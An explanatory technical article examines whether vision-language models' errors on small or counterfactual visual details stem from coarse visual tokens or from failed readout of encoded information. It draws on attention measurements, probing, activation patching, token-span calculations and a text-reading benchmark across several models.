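# Why vision-language models look at the right place and still answer wrong: coarse visual tokens or failed readout

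## How does a vision-language model get from an image to an answer?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. People use VLMs to read documents, operate software from screenshots and answer questions about photographs. They still make mistakes about what an image shows, and researchers disagree about where in the model those mistakes arise.

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) showed an older VLM called BLIP-2 a photograph with a bird in it and asked for the type of bird. BLIP-2 answered "white". When they cropped the photograph closer to the bird and kept the question the same, the probability of the right answer, "egret", went up. BLIP-2 seems to have lacked the detail that separates an egret from other white birds. It had not misread the word "type", since the answer improved without any change to the question.

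The other example comes from *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026). A VLM receives a picture of a blue banana and answers that the banana is yellow. The picture is a counterfactual image, meaning one that somebody has edited to contradict expectation. The example illustrates a class of errors that the paper studies in ten models. The banana need not be small or hard to see, so a lack of detail is a much less natural explanation here.

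A model may well be attending to the right object even when it answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues found about equally strong attention to the relevant region whether the answer was right or wrong. If so, the error comes from what the model has stored about that region or from how it uses that information afterwards. Telling these apart requires following an image through the model.

### From pixels to visual tokens

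The first step is to resize the image, and Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives the rule for Claude models. Claude processes an image in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, and each block becomes one visual token, the vector that represents that patch inside the language model. Newer Claude models have a limit of 4,784 visual tokens per image and 2,576 pixels on the long edge, while older ones have a limit of 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. The system shrinks larger images to fit. A 3840×2160 image becomes 2576×1449 on the newer models and 1456×819 on the older ones.

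A road sign 100 pixels wide in that frame shrinks to about 67 pixels on a newer model and 38 on an older one. Its token span, the number of visual tokens an object covers per side after resizing, is then roughly 2.4 or 1.4. A better camera does not necessarily increase the token span, because resizing may remove the extra pixels before the image reaches the model. An image can also be shrunk for exceeding the token limit alone. In Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide, a scanned A4 page of 1075×1520 pixels is within the older edge limit on both sides but would need 2,145 tokens, so it is resized to 924×1307.

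Other model families make this trade-off differently. Google's Gemma 3 works on images of 896×896 pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how its image encoder cuts each image into 4,096 patches of 14×14 pixels, and an averaging step then reduces the 64×64 grid of patches to 16×16. That leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering 56×56 pixels. The *Vision understanding* page in Google's Gemma documentation describes a scheme in which the user picks a budget of 70 to 1,120 tokens per image. Each token covers nine patches, so a budget of 280 tokens allows up to 2,520 patches, and this limit determines how much the image has to shrink.

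The image encoder is usually a vision transformer, a network that turns every patch into a vector and lets the patches exchange information in all directions. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, is a common choice. Because of this exchange, each vector also contains information from other patches. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, note that tokens inside an object's bounding box can carry information from outside the box. So although token span is a useful measure of how much space an object gets in the visual tokens, it doesn't strictly limit the information available to the model about that object.

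The connector then converts the encoder's output into the language model's input space. In LLaVA-1.5, a VLM that appears in many of the experiments, the connector is a two-layer network that leaves one token per patch. Many connectors also merge features from several patches. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses each 2×2 block of encoder features into a single visual token. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, joins the four vectors end to end before compressing them, as *Counting Circuits* (2026) explains, so the network can learn which differences to keep. Gemma 3 instead averages sixteen vectors into one, so fine distinctions survive only if the encoder has represented them in a form that averaging preserves. Unlike these connectors, BLIP-2's resamples the whole picture into a fixed set of tokens, none of which belongs to a particular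 patch, so the phrase "the tokens on the bird" in the egret example is imprecise for BLIP-2.

More visual tokens don't always help, because the language model has to sort through all of them. *ResVision* (2026) reports that two recent models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, both did best at 2,048 visual tokens in a sweep of fixed targets from 1,024 to 5,120. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) attributes many errors to losses in preprocessing, instabilities in the encoder, and attention that spreads too thin over long visual sequences, a problem that gets worse as resolution goes up.

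### From visual tokens to the first word

The language model receives the picture and the question as one sequence. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) writes it as

$$H^0 = (v_1, \dots, v_{N_V},\; t_1, \dots, t_{N_T}),$$

with the visual tokens $v$ first and the text tokens $t$ after them. The picture can take up most of the space. In the synthetic inputs that *Finite Interaction Lens* (2026) uses with a small Qwen3-VL model, 196 of the 218 tokens are visual. They form a 14×14 grid, laid out row by row, and the question comes after them.

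Each position in the sequence has its own vector, which passes through a stack of decoder layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. The vector is therefore the sum of the original token embedding and the output of every layer so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Information that one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some layer removes it.

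A decoder layer has two parts: a multi-layer perceptron, which processes information within a position, and attention, which moves information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). What the model has stored about the bird can therefore reach the end of the prompt only through attention, possibly by way of other tokens. The last token of the prompt is the answer position. The output layer turns that token's final state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the first word of the answer is chosen from those scores.

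Attention runs in many parallel units called heads. For one head, the contribution to the answer position $a$ is

$$o_a = W_O \sum_{j \le a} A_{a,j}\, v_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\, x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the matrix $W_V$ extracts from it a value vector $v_j$ (the symbol now covers text positions too). The head computes the attention weights $A_{a,j}$, which are positive and sum to one, by comparing a query from position $a$ with a key from each position $j$. $W_O$ writes the weighted sum of the values back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights, which determine where the head takes information from, are separable from the values, which determine what information it takes.

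Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on the tokens over the egret. If the states $x_j$ there encode a white bird and nothing finer, the head passes on only "white bird", and raising the weight to 0.9 makes that signal stronger but no more specific. Alternatively, $x_j$ may contain the details that distinguish an egret, but $W_V$ doesn't extract them or a later layer outweighs them. The attention map would look the same in all three cases.

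*Focus Matters* (Kim, Yoon and Kong, 2026) found a mismatch between attention weights and influence, though in the image encoder and not the language model. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the researchers replaced the values of the quarter of visual tokens with the least attention with the image's average value. A standard score for captions that mention absent objects fell from 45.0 to 30.8, compared with 39.6 when they did the same to a random quarter. Tokens that an attention map would show as nearly irrelevant were therefore contributing to the errors.

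In most current VLMs, the visual tokens come before the question, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*. Each position in this type of decoder can read only earlier positions, so the visual tokens have the same states whatever the user asks. A question about the bird therefore can't make the model encode the bird in more detail. The model can only select the information relevant to the question afterwards, at the text positions.

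Putting the question before the image tends to lower accuracy. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) tested both orders on five open models in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*. With Qwen3-VL-8B, putting the question first shifted the visual tokens toward concepts in the question, but accuracy on the NaturalBench test fell from 35.1% to 27.0%. This measure counts a group of linked questions as correct only if every answer in it is right. Three other models also did worse, and Gemma-3-27B showed no real difference. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* attributes the drop to the hundreds of image tokens that now separate the question from the answer position, which draws little information from the question. Anthropic also advises users to put images before text.

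Qwen3-VL follows a design called DeepStack, in which visual features enter the language model at its input and again at its first three decoder layers. Du and colleagues gave the input and the later entry points different versions of a photograph, with one object recolored in only one version. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when only the later entry points received the new color, compared with 5% when only the input did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recoloring the object only at the input changed 65–74% of answers, while recoloring it only at the later entry points changed none. What the visual tokens contain can therefore depend on which layer is examined, and a finding about one DeepStack-style model may not apply to another.

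### Where the path can break

Under the resolution account, the tokens at the attended place do not carry enough detail to identify the object. Resizing, patch size and merging have together removed that detail, and later layers cannot recover it. The egret is a natural example of this.

According to the readout account, the visual tokens contain the answer, but later layers do not use it. This can happen in two ways. In retrieval failure, the encoded information never reaches the answer position in a usable form, which can happen even when training does not strongly favor another answer. In prior override, the model gives the answer its training favors instead of the one encoded in the tokens, such as "yellow" for a blue banana.

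The literature has several names for these failures. Veikherman and colleagues describe visual-utilization failures, which match the readout account, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' "arbitration failure" is close to prior override. The terms for the opposite problem, "visual-representation failure" and "perceptual blindness", are broader than the resolution account because they also cover cases where the image has plenty of pixels but the encoder never learned the relevant distinction.

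An image encoder can represent two different images almost identically. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) identifies "CLIP-blind pairs", which are images that CLIP represents as nearly the same (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, places far apart (below 0.6). A benchmark built on such pairs covers nine kinds of difference, including orientation, number and viewpoint. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP raised its average score on this benchmark. The improvement from changing CLIP's weights suggests that missing pixels did not cause all of the errors.

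*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) provides suggestive evidence of retrieval failure. The study examined the image encoders of six VLMs using 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL had hardly responded to changes in the image. Simple classifiers on the encoders' features could tell altered images from unaltered ones with 72–79% accuracy, yet the models' answers rarely changed. This evidence is limited because guessing would be right about half the time if the two kinds of image were equally common, and because an encoder can register that something in an image has changed without encoding the fact that the question asks for.

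The accounts are also harder to separate than the two opening examples suggest. A model that cannot make out the color of a tiny blue banana will probably guess "yellow", because bananas usually are. The same wrong answer can come from missing detail or from an override, so researchers have to examine the model's internal processing to find the cause.

### Three tools and what each account predicts

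A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a given fact from a model's internal states. If a probe can read "red" from the tokens on a traffic light that the model called green, those tokens probably contained the color. Veikherman and colleagues caution that neither a probe's success nor its failure is proof, since a probe can succeed on a spurious cue or miss a signal that is present.

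The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. For a state $h^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$, the score of word $t$ is $\mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell)}) \cdot W[t]$, where LN is the final normalization and $W[t]$ is the output layer's vector for that word. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use it at the answer position to track "blue" and "yellow" across layers. Abhinandan and colleagues apply it to visual tokens and find that patches showing a crowd at a match decode to "soccer".

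Activation patching changes a model's internal states, whereas probes and the logit lens only read them. In the version that *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) focuses on, researchers overwrite some internal states during a run with states saved from a run on a different input, then observe how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a text example. If a state from "The Eiffel Tower is in" is patched into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts.

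The table lists the expected test results for errors where the model attended to the right object. Enlarging an object adds detail, but it also gives the object more tokens and more chances for attention to pick it up, so a gain alone does not rule out retrieval failure. Copying the answer position's final state from a successful run will transfer the right answer whichever account is correct, so the informative swaps are at the visual tokens or in earlier layers. If the encoder never learned the distinction, a probe should fail, as the resolution account also predicts, but enlarging the object should not help.

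| Test | Resolution account | Retrieval failure | Prior override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the object | The answer becomes correct once the token span is large enough | Little change, or some gain because more tokens carry the fact | The expected answer mostly persists |
| Probe the object's tokens at the original size | The probe fails on wrongly answered images | The probe does about as well on wrong answers as on right ones | Same as for retrieval failure |
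| Swap in states from another run | Visual tokens from a sharper view correct the answer | Sharper visual tokens change little; states further along the route to the answer position correct it | Sharper visual tokens change little; states from a run without the expectation correct it |
| Change the expected answer, keeping the visual detail the same | The guess follows the new expectation, right or wrong | The error largely remains | The correct answer appears once the expectation is weak or agrees with the image |

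## What does attention on the right region show?

Some wrong answers are partly right. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) reported that BLIP-2 read the word "moma" in a photograph as "ama". A model is unlikely to answer "ama" unless it has found the word, so BLIP-2 seemed to have located the word but misread its letters. Testing that inference on thousands of questions, rather than one example, requires a way to measure where a model attends, which Zhang and colleagues built for their 2025 paper.

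### Measuring attention to a region

For each layer of the language model, Zhang and colleagues record the attention from the answer position to each visual token, averaged over heads. In LLaVA-1.5, every visual token stands for one patch, so these weights already form a map of the image. For BLIP-2's resampled tokens, they also record how strongly each token drew on each patch inside the connector, and they multiply the two sets of weights to get the same kind of map.

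The raw map can mislead, because some patches receive a lot of attention whatever the user asks. To correct for this, they run the same image again with a generic instruction, "Write a general description of the image." If $a_p(q)$ is the attention on patch $p$ under the question and $a_p(q')$ is the attention under the generic instruction, the relative attention is

$$r_p = \frac{a_p(q)}{a_p(q')}.$$

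A patch of empty sky that gets 0.10 attention under both the question and the instruction scores 1. A patch on a shop sign that gets 0.006 under the question and 0.002 under the instruction scores 3, even though its raw attention is much lower.

The last step compares places in the image. TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in photographs, makes it possible to draw a box around the text that answers each question. For this true box $B$, the attention ratio is

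$$R = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} r_p}{\text{average of } \sum_{p \in B'} r_p \text{ over all boxes } B' \text{ of the same size}}.$$

If the relative attention in the true box adds up to 12 and the average box of that size has 8, the ratio $R$ is 1.5. Zhang and colleagues interpret this ratio using Markov's inequality, which implies that at most $1/R$ of the boxes can hold at least as much attention as the true one. A ratio of 4 therefore puts the true box in the top quarter, but a ratio of 1.5 guarantees only the top two-thirds, which is weak evidence for a single image.

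Zhang and colleagues found that the ratio, averaged over TextVQA's validation set, was significantly above 1 in most layers of all four models they tested (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL). By the same measure, attention was about as strong for wrong answers as for right ones. They had considered whether VLMs struggle with small objects because the models cannot find them or because the models cannot make out the details. The attention results counted against the first explanation, so the researchers concluded that the limit is perception.

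In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared individual tokens instead of boxes. They used VisualCOT, a dataset in which people have marked the region each answer depends on. A visual token counts as evidence if its patch overlaps that region at all. For each layer, they compared the average attention on evidence tokens with the average on the other visual tokens, separately for right and wrong answers. They tested six models from the LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families on questions about documents, receipts, infographics and text in photographs. The first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Deeper layers attended much more to the evidence, even when the model answered wrong.

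They also scored how well attention separates evidence tokens from other tokens. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen evidence token gets more attention than a randomly chosen other token, so 50% means no separation. The layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 84%, and its best four averaged 92%. Gemma-3-4B scored lower, at 65% and 80%. Scores also varied with the kind of image. Attention averaged over the deeper half of the 7B LLaVA model's layers scored 88% on TextVQA but under 72% on infographics. So VLMs probably don't always attend to the right region, and some of their errors on crowded pages may be failures to find it.

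Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues concluded that VLMs encode the evidence reliably but underuse it. In one of their examples, the model wrongly connected the word "logitech" in the image with "nano receiver". They suggest that the two terms often appear together in training text and that the image did not overcome this association, which would make the error a prior override. They then built a method that highlights the attended region in the image.

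### Why the same observation supports both conclusions

Both groups reasoned by elimination, but from different lists of possible causes. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the models fail to locate the object or fail to perceive its details. Liu and colleagues asked whether the models fail to perceive the evidence or fail to use it, and they treated attention to the evidence as a sign of perceiving it. So "perceive" means making out details in the first paper and roughly "attend to" in the second. Once attention had ruled out a failure to locate the evidence, Zhang and colleagues were left with a failure to perceive details, and Liu and colleagues with a failure to use the evidence.

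A numerical version of the egret example shows why attention cannot settle this. Suppose a picture shows either an egret or a white ibis, and one head at the answer position puts 80% of its weight on the single token over the bird. The other 20% goes to background tokens, and we set their value vectors to zero for simplicity. Each value vector has two components. The first represents "white bird", and the second is positive for an egret and negative for an ibis. If we leave out the output matrix $W_O$, the head outputs the bird token's value vector multiplied by 0.8.

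| | (a) Values nearly equal | (b) Values clearly different |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the bird | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Value vector for an egret | (1.00, 0.02) | (1.00, 0.90) |
| Value vector for an ibis | (1.00, −0.02) | (1.00, −0.90) |
| Head output for an egret | (0.80, 0.016) | (0.80, 0.72) |
| Head output for an ibis | (0.80, −0.016) | (0.80, −0.72) |
| Components that later layers use | Both | Only the first |

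In case (a), the outputs for the two birds differ by only 0.032. If the rest of the model favors "ibis" by more than that, it will answer "ibis" for both birds. Raising the attention to 100% would increase the difference to only 0.04. In case (b), the difference is 1.44, which would be more than enough to distinguish the birds, but later layers don't use the component that carries it. They receive the same 0.80 for either bird, and the model again answers "ibis" for both.

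More generally, if the attention weight $A$ and the background stay the same, the difference between the head's outputs for the two birds is

$$\Delta o = A\,(v_{\text{egret}} - v_{\text{ibis}}),$$

and an attention map shows only $A$. The resolution account and the readout account disagree about the term in brackets and about what happens to $\Delta o$ afterwards.

Both accounts predict the two papers' finding that attention is similar for right and wrong answers, so the finding doesn't help decide which account is right. When the picture does show an ibis, the model in the example answers correctly, with the same 80% of its attention on the bird.

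The value vectors alone would not fully settle the question. Nearly equal values, as in case (a), fit the resolution account only if the underlying states of the bird token are also nearly equal. If those states differ, the head has failed to extract the difference, which would be a retrieval failure.

If a model attends to the wrong bird, it may answer wrong even with detailed tokens and a reliable readout. Attention to the right bird makes that explanation much less likely, which is a reason to take coarse tokens and failed readout seriously as explanations.

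More recent results are ambiguous in the same way. In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned long passages of text into images and asked four VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, questions about them. In roughly the first half of the layers, the models attended no more to the relevant sentences than to the rest. In later layers, attention to the relevant sentences rose sharply whether the answer was right or wrong, though it was slightly lower for wrong answers, mostly in the two GLM models.

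Zeng and colleagues call this "localization-without-utilization", which favors the readout account. But their remedy was to draw the relevant sentences 1.5 times larger. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this changed 21.9% of 1,000 answers from wrong to right and 5.5% from right to wrong. Larger letters cover more visual tokens, so the resolution account explains this gain at least as well, and the attention results alone give no reason to prefer the readout account.

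### Weaknesses of the measure

Both the attention ratio and the token comparison average over heads, and the average may not describe any single head well. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's average map looked noisy and uninformative, but a few individual heads consistently picked out the object that a phrase referred to. Three of those heads were enough to locate the object about as well as some models trained for that task. If one of a layer's 32 heads puts 64% of its weight on the object and the others put none there, the average is only 2%. The average can therefore be low even when one head attends strongly to the object, and it can also be high because of heads that have little effect on the answer.

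Some visual tokens also receive a lot of attention regardless of what they show. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, call these visual attention sinks. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sinks stayed in the same places whether the text token was "knife" or "cup", and removing them had little effect on the model's answers. Papers disagree about where the sinks come from. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) traces some of them to the image encoder, which typically produces unusually large vectors for three to five tokens per image. The language model gives these tokens about seven times as much attention as the rest. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) instead reports that the language model mostly disregards the encoder's sinks and uses a different small set of tokens, which are nearly identical from image to image.

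Relative attention is a sensible correction for sinks, because a token that gets the same attention under both prompts scores 1. But it may introduce another bias. A general description of a street probably mentions the cars but not the lettering on a small sign, so the sign gets little attention under the generic instruction. Dividing by that small number gives the sign a high score even if the question adds only a little attention. Liu and colleagues' comparison does not divide this way. Sinks outside the evidence raise the average for the other tokens, which makes their finding harder to obtain, while a sink inside the marked region would inflate the average for the evidence.

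Group averages are a more serious problem for anyone explaining a particular error. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 70 have an attention ratio of 3 and 30 have a ratio of 0.5. The average is 2.25, well above 1, even though the model attended to the right box less than to a typical one in 30 cases. Zhang and colleagues' confidence intervals measure only the precision of the average, so we can't tell from them how many individual errors fit it.

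Studies that look at individual answers have found weak and mixed relationships between attention and correctness. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharply focused attention predicts a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Across 3,090 items, two measures of focus had correlations of 0.001 and −0.012 with correctness. Accuracy did depend on the attended patches, since hiding the 30% with the most attention lowered it by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The two focus measures capture how concentrated attention is, not whether it is on the right object, so the correlations don't directly test the attention ratio. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of one model did better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.725.

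One example looks like a readout error. PaliGemma wrongly answered "no" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, although its attention was concentrated on a single region. Under the logit lens, "yes" became more likely through the first ten layers but lost its lead at layer 14. But that early lead might also reflect a general tendency to say yes, regardless of whether the model saw the collar.

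*Mind's Eye* (2026) found a clearer link on visual puzzles with several answer options, where attention to the correct option had a correlation of 0.34 with success. Even in the quarter of cases with the most attention to the correct option, accuracy was only 35.7%, compared with more than 80% for people. When the models chose wrong, they attended about equally to the chosen option and the correct one. The correlation is hard to interpret because attention in a task like this may partly follow the choice instead of guiding it.

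Finally, a model can attend to the right box and miss the detail that matters. For example, an egret and a white ibis differ in the shape of the bill. If the bird covers nine visual tokens and only one includes the bill, a model could put all its attention on the other eight and still get a high attention ratio. Liu and colleagues' rule is even looser because it counts a token as evidence if just a corner of it touches the marked region. This is less of a problem for TextVQA, where the box surrounds the answer itself, but a model might still attend to three letters of a word and miss the fourth. When the whole bird fits into one token, an attention map can't show whether the model is looking at the bill or the body.

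### Attending to one place and writing down another

Some VLMs can zoom in on part of an image by writing the coordinates of a box, which a tool then crops and enlarges. In *ConFoThinking*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used this setup to compare where a model attends with where it draws the box. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, a benchmark of small details in high-resolution images, and selected cases where the final answer was wrong and the model's box barely overlapped the true one (the shared area was less than 10% of the total area the two boxes covered).

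For each layer, they divided the average attention per visual token inside a box by the average over the whole image. In the middle layers, this ratio was higher for the true box than for the box the model wrote, but in the late layers it was lower. The same pattern appeared in Pixel Reasoner, another model that writes coordinates.

Measurements like this depend heavily on the choice of layer. On VisualCOT, attention to the true region peaked at layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B more often than at any other layer, but in only 19.3% of samples. The measurements also depend on the text used. Attention from a short description of what to look for, which GPT-5 wrote after seeing the image and the question, was more concentrated on the true region than attention from the question itself. A map that seems to show a model attending to the wrong region may therefore come from an unsuitable layer or set of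 words.

Wu and colleagues attribute the wrong coordinates to the late drift in attention, which fits the readout account. The case is stronger here than for the egret because the model has to report a location, and its attention points to one. But the error could also cause the drift. Once the model has chosen a wrong box, the layers that write its coordinates may attend to the place those coordinates describe. Wu and colleagues did not test whether changing the late attention would improve the coordinates.

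A model can do better without writing coordinates. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 92.1% accuracy on V* after it was trained to gather its attention on the target in one layer and a separate detector was trained to turn that attention into a box. The original model with its zoom tool reached 86.4%. However, the training used the true boxes, so the model may also have become better at finding the object.

The model may attend to the correct region without passing its location to later layers. If the attended token's value vector doesn't encode the patch's position, later layers can't copy the coordinates from it.

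## When do visual tokens become too coarse to identify an object?

If coarse tokens cause the errors, a model should fail to identify objects below a certain size, even when it attends to the right place. Researchers have looked for that size using photographs, technical drawings and printed codes, and their results differ a lot between models and tasks.

### Calculating the token span

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, write the token span of an object as

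$$S = \frac{m\,s}{t}.$$

Here $m$ is the object's side length in pixels in the original image (for a rectangular box, the square root of width times height), $s$ is the scale factor applied to the image before the model receives it, and $t$ is the side length of one token in pixels of the resized image.

LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336×336 pixels and cuts it into 14×14-pixel patches, which gives a 24×24 grid of 576 tokens. In a square photograph, a box that covers 0.5% of the area gets 0.005 × 576 ≈ 2.9 tokens, so its span (the square root of its token count) is √2.9 ≈ 1.7 tokens. Boxes around words are usually wider than they are high. If this box is three times as wide as it is high, it is about three tokens wide and one token high, and a six-letter word that fills it has about two letters per token.

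Large photographs lead to much smaller spans. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a car 20 pixels wide in an 8000×6000 drone photograph. On newer Claude models, the token limit determines how much an image of this shape shrinks. The photograph is reduced to about 2212×1659 pixels, a scale of 0.28, which leaves the car about 6 pixels wide. At 28 pixels per token, its span is about 0.2. A square object of that size would fill about 4% of its token's area, and the rest would show asphalt or other cars.

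Raising the token limit helps less than one might expect. If a model accepts $N$ tokens for an image of $W \times H$ pixels, the span can be at most

$$S \le m\sqrt{\frac{N}{WH}},$$

so doubling the number of tokens raises the maximum span by only 41%. Shi and colleagues work this out for an architectural drawing of 11,236×7,698 pixels with symbols 74 pixels wide. Within 2,500 tokens, each symbol has a span of 0.40. A span of 1.5 would take at least 35,000 tokens.

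A model may still represent an object whose span is below 1, because a token is a long vector that can in principle describe several small things at once. The model can't recover detail lost earlier, when shrinking the photograph merged neighboring pixels. *The Last Visible Pixel* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) argues that the limit within a patch is the finest signal it contains, which could be as small as one pixel. How close real models come to that limit has to be tested.

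### Small text in photographs

In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues grouped the TextVQA questions by how much of the image the box around the answer covers. Small answers cover less than 0.5% of the image (773 questions), medium ones 0.5–5% (2,411) and large ones at least 5% (1,186). In LLaVA-1.5, a large answer in a square image has at least 29 tokens.

They then cut out the smallest square containing the true box, enlarged it to the model's input size, and gave it to the model together with the original photograph. The true box takes care of finding the answer. A simple way to express the benefit is the net share of errors repaired,

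$$\frac{a_{\text{crop}} - a}{100 - a},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy in percent without the crop and $a_{\text{crop}}$ is the accuracy with it. The table gives both accuracies, with the net share in brackets.

| Model | Small answers | Medium answers | Large answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 (50%) | 19.6 → 52.0 (40%) | 36.3 → 45.7 (15%) |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 (61%) | 30.6 → 61.6 (45%) | 45.3 → 53.4 (15%) |
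| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 (50%) | 47.7 → 65.4 (34%) | 50.7 → 57.0 (13%) |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 (32%) | 65.1 → 75.5 (30%) | 68.6 → 71.1 (8%) |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 (29%) | 72.8 → 81.3 (31%) | 69.2 → 71.7 (8%) |

The crop fixed about half of LLaVA-1.5's errors on small text but only about an eighth of its errors on large text. This is roughly what we would expect if coarse tokens cause errors mainly on small text. Both fractions are net of any right answers that the crop turned wrong, so it may have fixed more errors than the table shows.

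Across all three groups, the crop fixed about 32% of LLaVA-1.5's errors. Most of the model's errors were on medium and large answers, where the crop helped less. So even though LLaVA-1.5 has only 576 visual tokens and the dataset tests reading text, enlarging the right place did not fix most errors.

Differences between the groups are harder to interpret than the effect of the crop. With the crop, LLaVA-1.5 did better on small text (70%) than on large text (57%). If the groups differed only in text size, the crop should have narrowed the gap between them, not reversed their order. The questions about large text are probably harder for some other reason, such as longer answers. Comparing the same question with and without the crop avoids this problem.

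GPT-4o scored much higher than LLaVA-1.5 without the crop and gained less from it. All five models are now old, and later services accept far larger images, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often current models fail for lack of detail.

### An eye exam for current models

Photographs differ in many ways besides the size of the object. *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects* therefore used text-reading as a stand-in for perception in general, and varied size, image quality, distractors and location independently. Vohra and Xu gave a similar test to seven current models in November 2026.

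Each test image shows a random five-character code in black on a small white label, on a plain gray background. A thick red ring around the label stays visible however much a service shrinks the image, so the model should find the text easily. The codes use 22 letters and digits, excluding look-alikes such as O and 0. An answer is correct only if all five characters match, so a blind guess would succeed about once in five million attempts.

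Vohra and Xu printed the codes at ten sizes, with capital letters from 4 to 128 pixels high, on four canvases from 1024×768 to 8000×6000 pixels. They tested each model setting on 800 images, with 20 codes for each combination of size and canvas. They fitted a curve to the share of codes read correctly and defined the readable size as the letter height where the curve crosses 50%. The table gives this height for some of the settings, in pixels of the original image.

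| Model and setting | 1024 canvas | 2048 canvas | 4096 canvas | 8000 canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, current limits | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, older limits | 4.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, current limits | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high (same as default) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
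| GPT-6 Luna, high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Every model could read letters 6 pixels high or smaller on the smallest canvas. On the largest, most settings needed letters about three to six times as high as on the smallest. From these results, Vohra and Xu predict that at default settings a model needs letters 10 to 13 pixels high to read half the codes on a 7680×4320 photograph. OpenAI's default setting rejects images of that size.

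If shrinking explains the whole increase, the readable size in tokens should be the same on every canvas. For Haiku at its current limits, it nearly is, even though the readable size in original pixels differs threefold. On the largest canvas, the 14.4-pixel letters are shrunk to about 4.0 pixels high, or 0.14 of a token. On the smallest, the 4.7-pixel letters are not shrunk and measure 0.17 of a token.

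Vohra and Xu called the curves aligned only if tokens fit the results clearly better than original pixels did and the readable sizes in tokens agreed within 25% across canvases. Tokens fit better wherever a service shrinks images, but only three settings met both conditions: Haiku at its current and older limits, and Luna at high. Sol at high and Sonnet came close, with readable sizes that varied by 25–40%.

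On the largest canvas, Claude's current limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older ones. If shrinking alone explains the difference, the older limits should require letters 1.74 times as high. Vohra and Xu measured 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the 4096 canvas, the ratio was about 1.55 for both models, less than shrinking alone predicts.

In the eye exam, Claude can still read a five-character code about half the time when the letters are a seventh of a token high. At that size, the whole code probably fits within the width of one token. So a newer model may be able to read text at two letters per token, as in the LLaVA-1.5 example, at least when the text is clean black print marked by a red ring.

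### Pixels or tokens?

Each visual token covers the same number of pixels in the image Claude receives. The alignment test therefore can't show whether Claude fails to identify small letters because they have too few pixels or because they take up too little of a token.

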